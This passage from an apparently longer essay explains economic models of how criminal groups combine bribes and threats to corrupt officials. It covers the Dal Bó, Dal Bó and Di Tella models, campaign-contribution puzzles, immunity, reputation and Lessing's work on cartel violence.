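| Bribing costs four times as much, β = 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

When punishing officials becomes four times as expensive, perhaps because the state gives judges proper bodyguards, the group relies mostly on money. Its bribe costs 64 to deliver and its punishment costs 4 × 20²/100 = 16, so the threshold is 80. Favours become harder to get, and officials who grant them earn more.

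The group makes a larger threat when fewer officials refuse, because it has to carry the threat out less often. With γ = 0.8, it pays four bribes for every punishment it inflicts, so it saves by keeping the bribe small and the threat large. The bribe of 20 costs it only 4. The punishment of 80 costs 64, but the group inflicts it only once for every four favours, which adds 16 to the cost of each favour and gives a threshold of 20. In this model, the group pays bribes only because some officials refuse them. If every official were corruptible, it would threaten the full 100, pay nothing and never have to punish anyone.

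The total violence an observer would see falls as the threat to each official rises. If half of a hundred officials are corruptible, the group punishes the other fifty, inflicting harm of 50 on each, or 2,500 in all. If eighty are corruptible, it punishes twenty and inflicts 80 on each, or 1,600 in all. A drop in attacks on officials may therefore mean that more of them are giving in.

In the last row, the state makes bribery harder but not violence, so the group shifts from money to threats. Fewer groups find it worth approaching officials, because the threshold has risen from 50 to 80, but those that do make harsher threats.

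A bribe of 20 appears in two rows of the table, once with the lowest threshold and once with one of the highest, so the size of a bribe is a poor guide to how common corruption is. An investigator who found that officials took small bribes could not tell from this alone whether the state had tightened its control of money or lost control of its officials.

If one knows how much groups have at stake, one can roughly estimate how many corrupt deals result from a fall in the threshold. Suppose there are a hundred groups, each facing one official, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 200. If the threshold falls from 100 to 50, the number of groups that make an offer rises from fifty to seventy-five, and the number that succeed rises from about twenty-five to about thirty-seven. The number of officials punished for refusing rises from none to about thirty-seven.

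Those punishments are a pure loss because they destroy something without giving the group anything of value, whereas a bribe transfers money. The group still uses punishment because the threat of it saves money on bribes, and the group does not bear the victim's loss.

### Tullock's puzzle of cheap favours

If threats lower the price of favours, they might explain a puzzle about politics in much less violent places. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was about $200 million, on which donors could have expected a return of $250 million to $300 million at ordinary rates. Yet the government spending and regulation supposedly at stake were worth hundreds of billions.

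Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same gap three decades later. Defence firms and people connected with them contributed $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. In 1985 the House of Representatives kept the sugar subsidy by 267 votes to 146. One researcher estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions, which came to $192,000. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years.

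Legal limits don't explain why donors gave so little. Companies, unions and other groups give to candidates through funds called political action committees, and only 4% of these committees' donations to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no such committee.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella suggested in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (2005) that politicians sell favours cheaply because they fear the buyers. A group that can damage a politician's career may get what it wants without making an explicit threat, because he would rather not have it as an enemy. In their 2006 paper they claimed only that threats explain the low prices "at least in part".

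Threats may not be needed to explain such small payments. In the paper's model, a group that cannot threaten anyone still pays only c, the cost to the official, and not π, the value of the favour. Supporting a sugar subsidy may have cost a congressman from a distant state almost nothing, so a few thousand dollars could have been enough without any fear. Threats lower the price from c to c − p, but the large gap between the price and the value of the favour comes from the assumption that one buyer names the price and nobody bids against it.

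The other half of the puzzle is why so many companies give nothing. Threats make this harder to explain, because cheaper favours should lead more groups to give. One possible answer is that companies relying on fear do not appear in the donation records, but that would be difficult to check.

Threats explain the missing money better in a model without violence or smears. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) modelled groups that can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent. Contributions that a group threatens but never makes do not appear in any record, which would account for some of the missing money. In an earlier draft, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), both candidates in a close enough race end up supporting the group and neither receives anything. Each would be better off if both refused, but neither can risk letting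 the other have the money. In a one-sided race the threat is presumably weaker, because the favourite has no reason to fear money given to a certain loser, so the group has to pay. This fits Chamon and Kaplan's prediction that special interests give mainly to candidates who win easily. Unlike standard models, theirs also predicts that a group gives to only one side of a race.

Other researchers doubt that there are many cheap favours to explain. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated that individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised in the 2000 elections, with some 21 million people giving an average of about $115 each. Such donors are unlikely to have been calculating a return. The researchers concluded that giving is mostly a kind of consumption, which people do because they like it. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in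 Politics* (2013) offers another explanation. Some firms spend heavily on politics and get nothing, while others spend little and gain a great deal, so the average return is modest and an uncertain investor does well to stay out. The sugar vote would then be an unusual success and a poor guide to the typical return.

The low price of favours in Washington is therefore weak evidence that threats lower the price of bribes. Colombia would be a better test because the threats there are well documented, but almost nobody knows how large the bribes were.

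### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2006 model assumes the official is certain that the group will do what it says. Suppose instead that he puts the chance of punishment at one half in the example where the group offers 50 and threatens 50. The threat is then worth only 25 to him, so he wants a bribe of 75 and turns down the 50, as does every other official who shares his doubts. A group that overestimated its reputation in this way would obtain no favours and have a hundred officials to punish. It might well leave them unpunished, since punishment costs money and can't bring back the favour. The 2005 paper tries to explain the official's belief by the group's need for a reputation.

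Dal Bó and colleagues gave other reasons why a group might carry out a threat. Punishment may replace an obstinate official with a more willing one, or keep the official too busy defending himself to do his job. These benefits would reduce the net cost of punishing, much as a lower ρ does, and shift the offer further towards threats. In Colombia, however, the traffickers could not count on a more willing successor. After one prosecutor in the Hoyos case gave way to a threat, his replacement was murdered.

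In the model, the group also makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An official who can bargain will get more. In an example that ignores the costs of delivery, the favour is worth 150 to the group, and the two sides settle halfway between the least the official would take and the most the group would pay. With no threat, the least he would take is 100, so they settle on 125. With a threat of 50, the least he would take is 50, so they settle on 100. The threat still lowers the bribe, as Dal Bó and colleagues said it would, but by 25 instead of 50. With bargaining, the bribe also rises with the value of the favour, which it does not do under a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

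A trial judge with no bodyguard probably could not haggle with the Medellín cartel, so the assumption that officials have no bargaining power seems reasonable for her. It is less reasonable for an official with rival buyers. An official caught between two cartels may also be punished whichever one he helps, and the model does not cover his case because it has only one pressure group.

The result that the group always uses both tools depends on how the costs rise. Suppose that delivering a bribe of 50 costs exactly 50, while punishments cost p²/100 as before. If half the officials are corruptible, the group still offers a bribe of 50 and threatens a punishment of 50, although the threshold is now 75. But if more than two thirds are corruptible, it stops offering bribes and threatens the full 100. Dal Bó and colleagues noted that when bribes are straight transfers, their result needs the further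 assumption that a severe enough punishment is expensive to inflict. A state where most officials give in could therefore see extortion without bribery.

Real punishments also do not come in small, cheap steps. As Schelling pointed out, a group needs gunmen before it can make its first serious threat, and the model leaves out this fixed cost. Suppose the favour in the first example is worth 120. The group would then earn an average of 10 per official approached with bribes alone, and 35 with bribes and threats. If gunmen cost 1,000, hiring them is worthwhile only if the group approaches more than forty officials. A cartel with cases in every court in Medellín would easily reach that number, but a businessman with one lawsuit would do better to stick to bribery.

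The hardest thing to explain with the model is why the Medellín cartel was known for paying bribes when it also threatened death. Most people would rather do almost any favour than die, so for a judge who is sure that the threat is real, p must be far larger than c. The minimum bribe, c − p, is then below zero, so she would pay the cartel to let her grant the favour. Dal Bó and colleagues reached the same result in the 2005 paper, where a group that can do enough harm collects money from its targets and looks more like a mafia than a lobby.

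The model fits better if p is the harm an official expects, meaning the loss from being killed multiplied by the chance of being killed. Going by the Colombian figures, that chance was well below one for most officials, since about one judge in a hundred had been murdered while perhaps one in three had received threats. A judge who thinks she would probably go unpunished for refusing may still want money to comply. On this reading, the cartel chose how reliably to kill, and it had to pay bribes because its killings were uncertain.

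## 2006: the prediction that threats change who seeks office

In the worked example, every official the group approached ended up 50 worse off, whether he took the bribe or refused it. Anyone thinking of becoming a judge or a mayor where such groups operate can foresee that loss, and some will choose other work. Dal Bó and colleagues made this choice the first stage of their 2006 model. They concluded that threats leave a country with less able officials as well as more corruption.

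### Public office or private work

The model measures a person's ability by what he could earn in a private job. He applies for public office if he expects it to be worth at least that much, counting any bribe, any punishment and the cost of a corrupt act. A recruiter who can see everyone's ability then picks the most able applicant. If office is worth 200, everyone who could earn up to 200 elsewhere applies, and the post goes to someone with an ability of 200. The ability of officials therefore always equals the value of office.

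Without a pressure group, office is worth the wage, w. It is still worth w if the group can only bribe, because the bribe then exactly offsets the official's loss from yielding.

When the group can also threaten, it lowers the bribe to c − p. An official who yields then ends up with

w + b − c = w + (c − p) − c = w − p.

An official who refuses the bribe is punished and also ends up with w − p. The payoffs are equal because the group offers only the smallest bribe that works. The threat therefore lowers the value of office from w to w − p, and so the ability of officials falls by the same amount.

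Suppose the wage is 200 and yielding costs the official 100, as before. If punishments cost the group four times as much to deliver as bribes, it threatens a punishment of 20, and officials have an ability of 180. If punishments and bribes cost the same, it threatens a punishment of 50, and officials have an ability of 150.

In this model, the best applicant always gets the job, but better people have not applied. The result requires only that a stronger pool of applicants tends to produce a stronger official, so Dal Bó and colleagues applied it to elections as well as appointments.

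A government could respond by raising the wage to 250, which would bring back people with an ability of 200 despite the threat of 50. It would then pay 250 for officials whom a safe country could hire for 200. If the threat is death, the raise needed could be enormous, and Dal Bó and colleagues thought it might be cheaper to limit the groups' influence instead.

"Plata o Plomo?" also assumes that nobody bribes or threatens people in private jobs. It defends this as a difference of degree, because a firm's owners have more reason to watch a manager than each citizen has to watch an official. The difference may be small in a city where gangs also extort shops and businesses. If private work is as dangerous as public office, the danger gives nobody a reason to choose private work instead.

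Dal Bó and colleagues' examples of reluctant candidates come from politics without gunmen. In 2001 Michael Portillo hesitated to run for the leadership of Britain's Conservative Party because he feared an anti-gay smear campaign, though he eventually ran. Their 2002 working paper adds Carlos Reutemann, then Argentina's most popular politician, who declined to run for president. He said only that he had seen things he did not like, and never made clear what they were. The examples suggest that candidates think about such attacks, but not that the attacks deter able candidates more than others.

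### The older worry about bribes and talent

Economists had previously worried that corruption made public office too attractive. In 1974 Anne Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* that people choose careers by their expected income, including bribes. If government jobs require a degree, more people will pay for one, and some will stay unemployed while they wait for an appointment. Krueger counted the effort people spend competing for posts that bring in bribes as waste, whereas economists had often treated a bribe as just a transfer from one person to another.

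Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, worried more about the loss to business. In their model, the ablest entrepreneur sets the pace of technical progress, so a country grows more slowly if its ablest people prefer to live off other people's wealth. Their examples include imperial China and medieval Europe, where government service, with its opportunities for taking bribes, was the main career for the ablest people. In India, they reported, people paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for posts with the power to allocate supposedly free water to farmers. They also found that countries with a larger share of students in engineering grew faster and those with a larger share in law grew slower, but this is weak evidence about officials who take bribes.

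This worry does not arise in the 2006 model even when groups can only bribe, because a bribe of c just covers what yielding costs the official. Bribes attract people to office only if officials can bargain for more than c. In the earlier bargaining example, an unthreatened official got 125 for a favour that cost him 100. With a wage of 200, that makes office worth 225, which would attract people whose private jobs pay between 200 and 225.

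People who paid large sums for posts controlling water must have expected to keep much of the money the posts brought in. A farmer who needs water can't easily threaten the official who controls it, so the official can set the bribe. But a judge hearing a cartel's case has less power to set a bribe because the cartel can easily threaten her. One country could have both problems, with able people competing for posts in customs and licensing while avoiding the criminal courts.

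### Cheaper bribes and wider discretion

When groups can threaten officials, cheaper bribery can make office less attractive. If groups can only bribe, it should make office more attractive, provided officials have any bargaining power. For example, β, the cost parameter for bribes, might fall from 1 to 0.5, perhaps because banks stop checking large deposits, while ρ, the cost parameter for punishments, stays at 1. The group then raises its bribe from 50 to about 67 and lowers its threat from 50 to about 33. The entry threshold falls from 50 to about 33.

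For an official facing a group with 60 at stake, the value of office rises from 150 to about 167, because the group now threatens him with 33 instead of 50. A group with 40 at stake used to leave its official alone, because 40 was below the old threshold. Now it approaches him, and because every active group uses threats, the value of his office falls from 200 to about 167.

People deciding whether to apply care about the average value of office, since they may not know which groups they will face. If groups' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 200, cheaper bribery raises that average from about 163 to about 172. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 60, it lowers the average from about 192 to about 185, because many small groups become active and few large groups were making threats before. Cheaper bribery therefore harms the quality of officials most where favours are mostly small.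 Cheaper threats can only lower the value of office, because active groups threaten more and some inactive groups begin to threaten.

Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar result for discretion, meaning how much an official can give away. Suppose a new law cuts the most an official can give a group from 60 to 40. With β and ρ both at 1, the group gives up, and the value of office rises from 150 to 200. A cut in the favour from 200 to 60 would change nothing, because the group would remain active and its threat does not depend on the size of the favour.

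The 2006 paper acknowledges that discretion may also attract able people, who want room to use their skills. Murphy and colleagues argued that officials with bargaining power may profit from discretion too. The 2006 result is therefore one effect of discretion, which may or may not be the largest.

Limiting one official's discretion may also move the danger to another. If sentencing rules leave a judge no choice, a cartel has less reason to threaten her and more reason to threaten the prosecutor who chooses the charge. Colombia's traffickers seem to have made a similar switch after the extradition ruling, from threatening justices to threatening politicians.

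### Immunity from prosecution

A group that wants to hurt an official can also bring false charges against him. Many countries give some officials immunity from prosecution, at least while they are in office. If groups could only bribe officials, immunity would protect only the guilty. Dal Bó and colleagues argued that immunity can reduce corruption when groups also use the courts to hurt officials.

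The main example is Argentina's central bank. Banks that disliked its decisions could easily take its officials to court, and one former president of the bank had at one point faced 32 legal actions. During the financial crisis of 2002, the bank's new president, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity, partly because he was struggling to attract respected professionals to its board. Congress refused, and he resigned. According to the working paper, a former president said that fourteen distinguished professionals had turned down the job. But they had other reasons to refuse, since the economy had collapsed and the banks had been closed for months.

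In the model, θ (theta) is the share of bribe-takers whom the courts catch. To keep things simple, it is also the share of false accusations that they throw out. The degree of immunity, i, runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete protection. A corrupt official suffers a moral cost m in any case, and loses both his wage and the bribe if the courts catch him. An official who accepts the bribe can expect

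(w + b)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − m,

and one who refuses can expect

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p.

Immunity raises both amounts, since it protects guilty officials from real investigations and innocent officials from false ones. Whether it makes bribery harder or easier depends on which amount rises more.

Suppose the wage is 100, the moral cost of taking a bribe is 50, and the group threatens legal harassment that would cost the official 40. Weak courts catch only 10% of bribe-takers and throw out only 10% of false charges. An official who refuses expects to lose 36 and keep 64. One who accepts has a 90% chance of keeping his wage and the bribe but bears the moral cost either way, so he needs a bribe of about 27 to do as well. Complete immunity removes both risks, so the official can refuse and keep 100, and the group has to pay him 50 to cover his moral cost.

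If the courts catch 80% of bribe-takers and throw out 80% of false charges, an official who refuses a bribe expects to lose 8. Accepting gives him a one in five chance of keeping his wage and the bribe, so he needs a bribe of 610. With complete immunity, he needs only 50.

| Share the courts get right | Immunity | Value of office | Bribe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 64 | 27 |
| 10% | Complete | 100 | 50 |
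| 80% | None | 92 | 610 |
| 80% | Complete | 100 | 50 |

With these numbers, immunity makes bribery more expensive if the courts get fewer than about 21% of cases right, and cheaper if they get more right. It raises the value of office either way, but with good courts the rise is small and the price of a favour falls sharply. Dal Bó and colleagues found that a country with good courts may face this trade-off more generally, because immunity attracts abler officials but increases corruption. The example holds the threat at 40. In the full model the group also adjusts its threat, and it would have no reason to make this threat against an official with complete immunity.

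If a cartel threatens murder, immunity from prosecution does nothing for an official who refuses a bribe, but it still protects one who accepts, so a smaller bribe is enough to corrupt him. In Colombia, immunity could have reduced corruption only where groups relied on false charges to pressure officials.

Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2020), in *Immunity*, measured the protection of heads of government, ministers and legislators in 90 countries and found more corruption where immunity was stronger, after allowing for other common causes. Their earlier *Documentation of Immunity Coding* (2013), which covered 73 democracies, found the same pattern where courts were independent, as the 2006 model predicts. Where courts were weak and open to political pressure, the relationship was unclear, so the data did not clearly show the benefit of immunity that the model predicts there. A 2013 draft of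 *Immunity* suggests one possible reason, which is that immunity may attract dishonest people to office. The 2006 model does not include this effect because its applicants differ only in ability.

### The vicious circle

Dal Bó and colleagues also considered what happens if the cost of threatening officials depends on the officials, rather than being fixed as assumed so far. Weak officials run the police and courts badly, which makes threats cheaper. Cheaper threats lower the value of office, so the next officials are weaker still. Smears may have a similar effect, because voters who already expect bad politicians may more readily believe an accusation.

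In an invented example, the quality of law enforcement, g, equals the ability of the previous officials, and ρ equals (g/40)², so better law enforcement makes punishment more expensive. The wage is now 100, yielding still costs an official 100, half of officials are corruptible, and the group always has enough at stake to be active.

If law enforcement starts at 80, ρ is 4. The group threatens 20, office is worth 80, and the next officials also have an ability of 80, so nothing changes. If law enforcement starts at 30, the abilities of successive officials are about 36, 45, 56 and 66, rising towards 80. If it starts at 15, their abilities are about 12, 9, 4 and 1, falling towards zero. The country therefore moves towards one of two stable outcomes, 80 or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below 20. A country at exactly 20 would stay there, but any small change would push it up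 or down.

In the bad outcome, nobody who could earn anything in a private job wants to be an official, and there is no law enforcement. The group doesn't need to bribe or threaten officials, because it can take what it wants without them.

Dal Bó and colleagues suggested that a temporary crackdown could therefore have a permanent effect. In the example, a country stuck at 15 would keep improving on its own if it raised law enforcement to 30 for a single round. If it reached only 18, the gains would disappear. A shock severe enough to take law enforcement from 80 to below 20 could also push a safe country the other way.

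Officials have little reason to break the circle, because better law enforcement protects future officials and doesn't directly reward those who provide it. A crackdown would need some other motive or outside help.

Dal Bó and colleagues claimed only that two stable outcomes are possible, depending on how well law enforcement deters threats. If ρ were (g/60)² in the example, every starting point would lead to collapse, and a temporary crackdown would only delay it. A government could not easily tell which case it was in.

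### Courage, honesty and other motives

The model treats ability as earning power and assumes that applicants care only about money and harm. Real candidates may also want to serve the public, gain status or fight the people making the threats. If everyone had an equally strong sense of duty, it would work like a higher wage, and threats would still lower the quality of officials. The prediction is less certain if people differ in how they see the job. Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, argued that who enters politics depends critically on how the costs of running vary between candidates of different quality. In the 2006 model, a given threat harms everyone equally.

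People also differ in honesty. In the basic model this does not affect who applies, because those who yield and those who refuse end up equally badly off. It does affect who applies if officials can bargain. In the earlier bargaining example, a threat of 50 led to a bribe of 100, so with a wage of 200, office is worth 200 to someone willing to yield and 150 to someone who will always refuse. Honest people would then be more likely to stay away. Dal Bó and colleagues recognised this difficulty in their working paper and suggested assuming that people learn how much they dislike corruption only after taking office. That may be true of some new judges, but people who apply in order to sell favours already know they are willing to be corrupt.

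Even without bargaining, an unscrupulous person may gain from the offer. Suppose the group cannot tell officials apart and offers everyone a bribe of 50 with a threat of 50. Someone who loses only 20 by yielding would value office at 200 + 50 − 20 = 230, more than in a country without corruption. The most able applicant could then be dishonest, in which case threats would have made officials less honest without making them less able.

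Danger may also attract people who are hard to frighten. Suppose someone minds the threatened punishment only half as much as others do. She refuses the bribe, because refusing leaves her with 175 and accepting would leave her with 150. Office is worth 25 more to her than to an ordinary applicant, and she may get the post because more capable but more fearful people did not apply. If enough such people took office, the group would win fewer favours and have to carry out more punishments.

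## Why officials believe the threat, and why some are still killed

The 2006 model assumed that the group punishes an official who refuses, although doing so has drawbacks for the group and does not win it the favour. A group that cared only about the case at hand would spare him, and an official who understood this would ignore the threat. The punishment must therefore bring some benefit beyond that case, and the obvious candidate is its effect on other officials.

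### One group and a line of officials

Dal Bó and colleagues developed this idea in a 2005 paper, published in 2007. In their model, one lasting group approaches officials one after another, and each official sees what happened to the earlier ones. The group offers each a bribe for a favour. If he refuses, it can inflict a harm r on him, at a cost to itself of k. In the 2006 model the group chose the severity of the punishment. Here r is fixed, and the question is whether the group will carry out the punishment. As before, yielding costs the official c, and a share γ of officials are able and willing to accept.

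The officials do not know whether the group they face is ordinary, punishing a refusal only when it expects to gain, or ruthless, punishing every refusal. They start out believing there is some chance, perhaps a small one, that it is ruthless, so an ordinary group can gain by punishing refusals as a ruthless one would. If it ever lets a refusal pass, everyone after that knows it is ordinary, and it has to pay the full c for each remaining favour.

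In the paper's example, all ten officials are corruptible (γ = 1), with c = 3, r = 1.3 and k = 1. Without a threat, the group must pay a bribe of 3 for each favour. An official who is certain of punishment for refusing will accept 3 − 1.3 = 1.7. Dal Bó and colleagues showed a typical path in which the first six officials get 1.7 and the bribe then climbs most of the way back to 3. By their formula, that path needs an initial belief between about 6% and 14%. The table uses 10%, and its last column shows how the bribes change if the belief is only one in a thousand.

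| Official | Chance that refusal brings punishment (belief 10%) | Bribe (belief 10%) | Bribe (belief 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 2nd | 100% | 1.70 | 2.42 |
| 3rd | 100% | 1.70 | 2.75 |
| 4th | 100% | 1.70 | 2.89 |
| 5th | 100% | 1.70 | 2.95 |
| 6th | 100% | 1.70 | 2.98 |
| 7th | 69% | 2.11 | 2.99 |
| 8th | 30% | 2.61 | 3.00 |
| 9th | 13% | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 10th | 10% | 2.87 | 3.00 |

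The reasoning starts with the last official and works backwards. An ordinary group would spare him because it no longer needs its reputation. He fears only the one-in-ten chance that the group really is ruthless. He counts that risk as a loss of 0.13, and he demands a bribe of 2.87.

Four officials come after the sixth. If he refused and the group spared him, those four would each want 3, or 12 in total. If the group punished him, they would accept about 10.4 in total. Punishing him costs the group 1 and saves it about 1.6, so even an ordinary group would do it. He can work this out, so he accepts 1.7.

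Only three officials come after the seventh. Punishing him for certain would save the group about 0.7 on their bribes, which is less than the punishment costs. But the group can't always spare him either, because if ordinary groups never punished at this stage, a punishment would prove that the group was ruthless and lower the last three bribes to 1.7 each. The group therefore sometimes punishes, at random, and the official demands a bribe between 1.7 and 3.

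Suppose that n officials remain, counting the present one, and that q is their belief that the group is ruthless. Apart from the last official, for whom it is simply q, the chance that a refusal brings punishment is

q × γⁿ⁻¹ × (r/k + 1)ⁿ⁻² × r/k,

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. The bribe is c minus r times that chance. With these numbers, each extra official in the line multiplies the chance by 2.3 until it reaches 1. A long line can therefore make up for a weak reputation. With ten officials to go, a belief of one in a thousand is just enough to make punishment certain.

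A faint suspicion that the group is ruthless keeps the bribe low only for the first official. The second wants 2.42, and across the whole line of officials the group saves about 8% of what it would have paid without threats. If officials think there is a 10% chance that the group is ruthless, it saves 31%.

The 2005 model extends one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982), in which an established firm fights new competitors to scare off later ones. In the 1982 model, a reputation that is too weak gains the firm nothing, because a competitor either enters the market or stays out. A bribe can fall by any amount, so in the 2005 model even the weakest reputation lowers it slightly, and reputation has an effect with as few as two officials in succession.

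A group may also make its threats more believable before it approaches any official. Dal Bó and colleagues suggested that this is why some activist groups that target companies publicise their leaders' history of direct action, and why lobbyists with known contacts in the press and the courts should be worth more to their employers. Cartels may sign their murders for the same reason.

The model assumes officials know why a colleague died. If they cannot tell whether he refused a bribe, took one from a rival or quarrelled with a neighbour, they learn little about the group from his death. Real officials also rarely know who will be last in line, so the price may never rise at the end, except perhaps when they expect the group to collapse. Dal Bó and colleagues added that the same game may have other equilibria. They showed that an ordinary group can sustain a reputation for killing, not that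 every group will.

They also applied the model to a judge who makes the threats himself. Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, took bribes from defendants. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, who had accused Maloney of using his courtroom for extortion, argued that Maloney had a reason to be harsh with defendants who did not pay, because it would frighten later ones into paying. When two men Maloney had sentenced to death sought a new trial, Judge Richard Posner replied that an incentive to be harsh did not show that Maloney had been harsher than he would otherwise have been.

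Dal Bó and colleagues claimed that their model settles the matter and that courts should review such sentences. The model supports Ayres on the incentive, provided that defendants knew what had happened to others. Whether any particular sentence was too heavy depends on the facts of Maloney's cases, and Posner's point on that question still holds.

### The FARC and the mayors

In the FARC's 2002 campaign, 222 of the 463 threatened mayors resigned and two died, which shows how effective a threat can be without a bribe when the group making it already has a reputation. (Dal Bó and colleagues say the campaign lasted two months, but it began in June and the newspaper article they cite is dated 15 July, so it may have been shorter.) The FARC made its demand of all the mayors at roughly the same time, so few could wait to see how it treated the first to refuse, and most must have relied on what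 they already knew of it.

About 240 mayors neither resigned nor died in those weeks, so the chance of dying for staying on was under 1%. In the model, sparing even one person who refuses exposes the group as ordinary, so the FARC's threat should have collapsed. But as far as the published account shows, the threat had no deadline, and a mayor still alive in August could not be sure whether the guerrillas had decided to spare him or had not yet been able to reach him. An open-ended threat is easier to maintain than the model's because the group can delay a punishment without admitting that it was bluffing.

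Killing a mayor also served the campaign directly, since its aim was to replace politicians who were unsympathetic to the FARC. The threat therefore depended less on a reputation for carrying out threats than a cartel's threat to a judge does, because the judge's successor may be no more willing to cooperate.

### Gunmen hired in advance, and impostors

Reputation is one of several possible reasons to believe a threat. In Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas's 1997 model, a gang commits itself by paying for the means of violence before it meets any victims, who cannot be sure how much it has spent. A gang with few potential victims never recovers this money, so no extortion takes place. When there are many victims, every stable outcome involves extortion and some actual violence. Threats work better against many targets in both this model and the 2005 one, but the 1997 model suits a new cartel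 better because a gang that has already paid its gunmen needs no record of past punishments to be dangerous.

Shopkeepers who pay the mafia have another reason for doubt, because the man asking for money may be an impostor. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) presents a model in which people's willingness to pay a feared mafia attracts impostors who use its name. Victims then sometimes refuse to pay, to weed the impostors out. Some of the people they refuse are real mafiosi, who punish them to restore the mafia's reputation. Once everyone is afraid again, the impostors return.

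Violence in this model never subsides permanently, and shocks such as a change in policing or a dispute over who leads the mafia can trigger it. Officials face a similar problem when a stranger claims to speak for a cartel. A judge who wrongly takes him for a fraud may be killed, although she might have given in if she had known who sent him.

### Officials who cannot accept, and officials who do

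In the ten-official example, everybody accepts and the group never harms anyone. This changes if some officials cannot or will not take a bribe. If one in ten is like this and the belief is still 10%, an ordinary group will punish any of the first six who refuse, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of those six will refuse.

One such punishment can also save the group as much in bribes as it costs. Suppose the eighth official in the original example unexpectedly refuses. If the group punishes him, the last two officials' belief that it is ruthless rises from 10% to 33%, and they settle for about 2.43 and 2.57. If it spares him, each wants 3. Punishing him therefore saves exactly 1 in bribes, which equals the cost of the punishment. This is why an ordinary group at this stage sometimes punishes and sometimes does not.

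Accepting the money is also dangerous. In the model in *Why are Mexican mayors getting killed by traffickers?* (Ríos, 2011), traffickers pay in advance, and they may kill a politician who keeps the money and lets the police act anyway. Ríos argued that mayors were safer from this while one party, the PRI, ran Mexico from the centre. The national leadership controlled mayors' careers and would have avenged them, and mayors often knew enough about federal plans to warn the traffickers. As power spread to states and towns, mayors still influenced local policing but lost much of that protection and information.

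When soldiers then raid a town, the traffickers cannot tell whether the mayor betrayed them or the federal government acted without telling him. Retaliating against the federal government is too dangerous, so they kill the mayor. In this model he has usually kept the bargain, and the traffickers know it. They kill him anyway because if they excused every mayor who blamed the federal government, others would start to cheat. A loyal official therefore faces some risk of death that he cannot control, which should raise the bribe he demands at the outset.

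Traffickers killed fifteen mayors in 2010 alone. Ríos based her account on more than a hundred interviews in towns with heavy trafficking, but she acknowledged that some speculation is unavoidable on this subject. Decentralisation also happened while the cartels were splitting and the army was moving against them, and these causes are hard to separate using a single country's history.

Officials face a similar trap when groups compete. A mayor who takes money from one cartel to protect its routes becomes an obstacle to its rivals. His safest choice may be to side with the group that seems more likely to kill him, even if it pays less, or to leave office.

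Some killings are meant to change the law and have little to do with how the victim answered an offer. Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, calls this violent lobbying, and his main example is Pablo Escobar's campaign against extradition. In *Bribes and bullets* (2016), he argued that violent lobbying is rare because every trafficker benefits from a change in the law, including those who didn't help pay for the bombs. Cartels at war with each other are unlikely to share the cost. Escobar could run his campaign because Colombia's traffickers were at peace with each other in the early 1980s and had set up ways to pool their money. In Mexico and Brazil, press reports of bombings, arson and similar terror were about a third as common as reports of attacks on police and other enforcers. In Colombia the two were equally common.

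### When a crackdown raises the price

Lessing argues, as he had already outlined in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, that most cartel violence against the state is part of haggling over bribes. In his model, a police officer names the price for leaving the cartel alone, and the cartel pays or refuses. If it refuses, she raids it and it loses part of its profits. Because she does not know how much the cartel has earned, she sometimes asks for more than it would lose in a raid, and the deal fails. Lessing contrasted this with the 2006 model, in which he believed the two sides always reach a deal and nobody suffers violence, but in that model the group punishes every official who cannot accept a bribe.

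Suppose a cartel's profits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and taking a bribe costs the officer c = 10. If a raid takes 40% of the profits, the officer does best to demand 25. The cartel pays only if it has earned more than 62.5, so the two sides fail to agree 62.5% of the time. If a crackdown lets raids take 80%, she demands 45, because a raid now costs the cartel more. They fail to agree slightly less often, and the police earn more in bribes.

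Now suppose the cartel fights back during raids and does the officer 30 worth of harm.

| Harm to the officer in a raid | Profits lost in a raid | Bribe demanded | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 0 | 80% | 45 | 56% |
| 30 | 40% | 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 80% | 30 | 37.5% |

The threat cuts the bribe by 15 in both cases. Tougher raids lead to fewer failed deals without the threat but more with it, and every failed deal under the threat is a gunfight. The officer's fear of violence stays the same while the money she can extract by threatening a raid doubles, so she pushes harder and the cartel refuses more often. This happens only if the harm from the cartel is greater than c, which in practice means police forces where officers fear the cartel more than an investigation or their own conscience. With a harm of 5, the crackdown would reduce the share of failed talks from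 56% to 53%.

The bribes can be very large. The head of trafficking in Rio de Janeiro's largest favela reported regularly paying half his revenue in bribes, and a trafficker arrested in Veracruz testified that he paid $2.5 million a month, about three quarters of his revenue. Both had reason to portray themselves as victims of the police. The manager of another Rio gang told Lessing that paying everything the police demanded would mean working for them, and that when there was no money, the police would get bullets.

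A cartel can also respond to a raid by hiding, as traffickers do in many Brazilian cities. Whether it fights depends partly on what Lessing calls the conditionality of repression, how much harder the state hits a cartel that uses violence than one that does not. If soldiers pursue every cartel with equal force, a cartel gains nothing by staying quiet, and arming itself at least lowers the bribes it pays. If the state goes easier on cartels that don't shoot, hiding becomes the better choice. In Lessing's model, enough conditionality always ends the fighting. So does enough force, but the amount needed may be more than a government can afford or the law allows.

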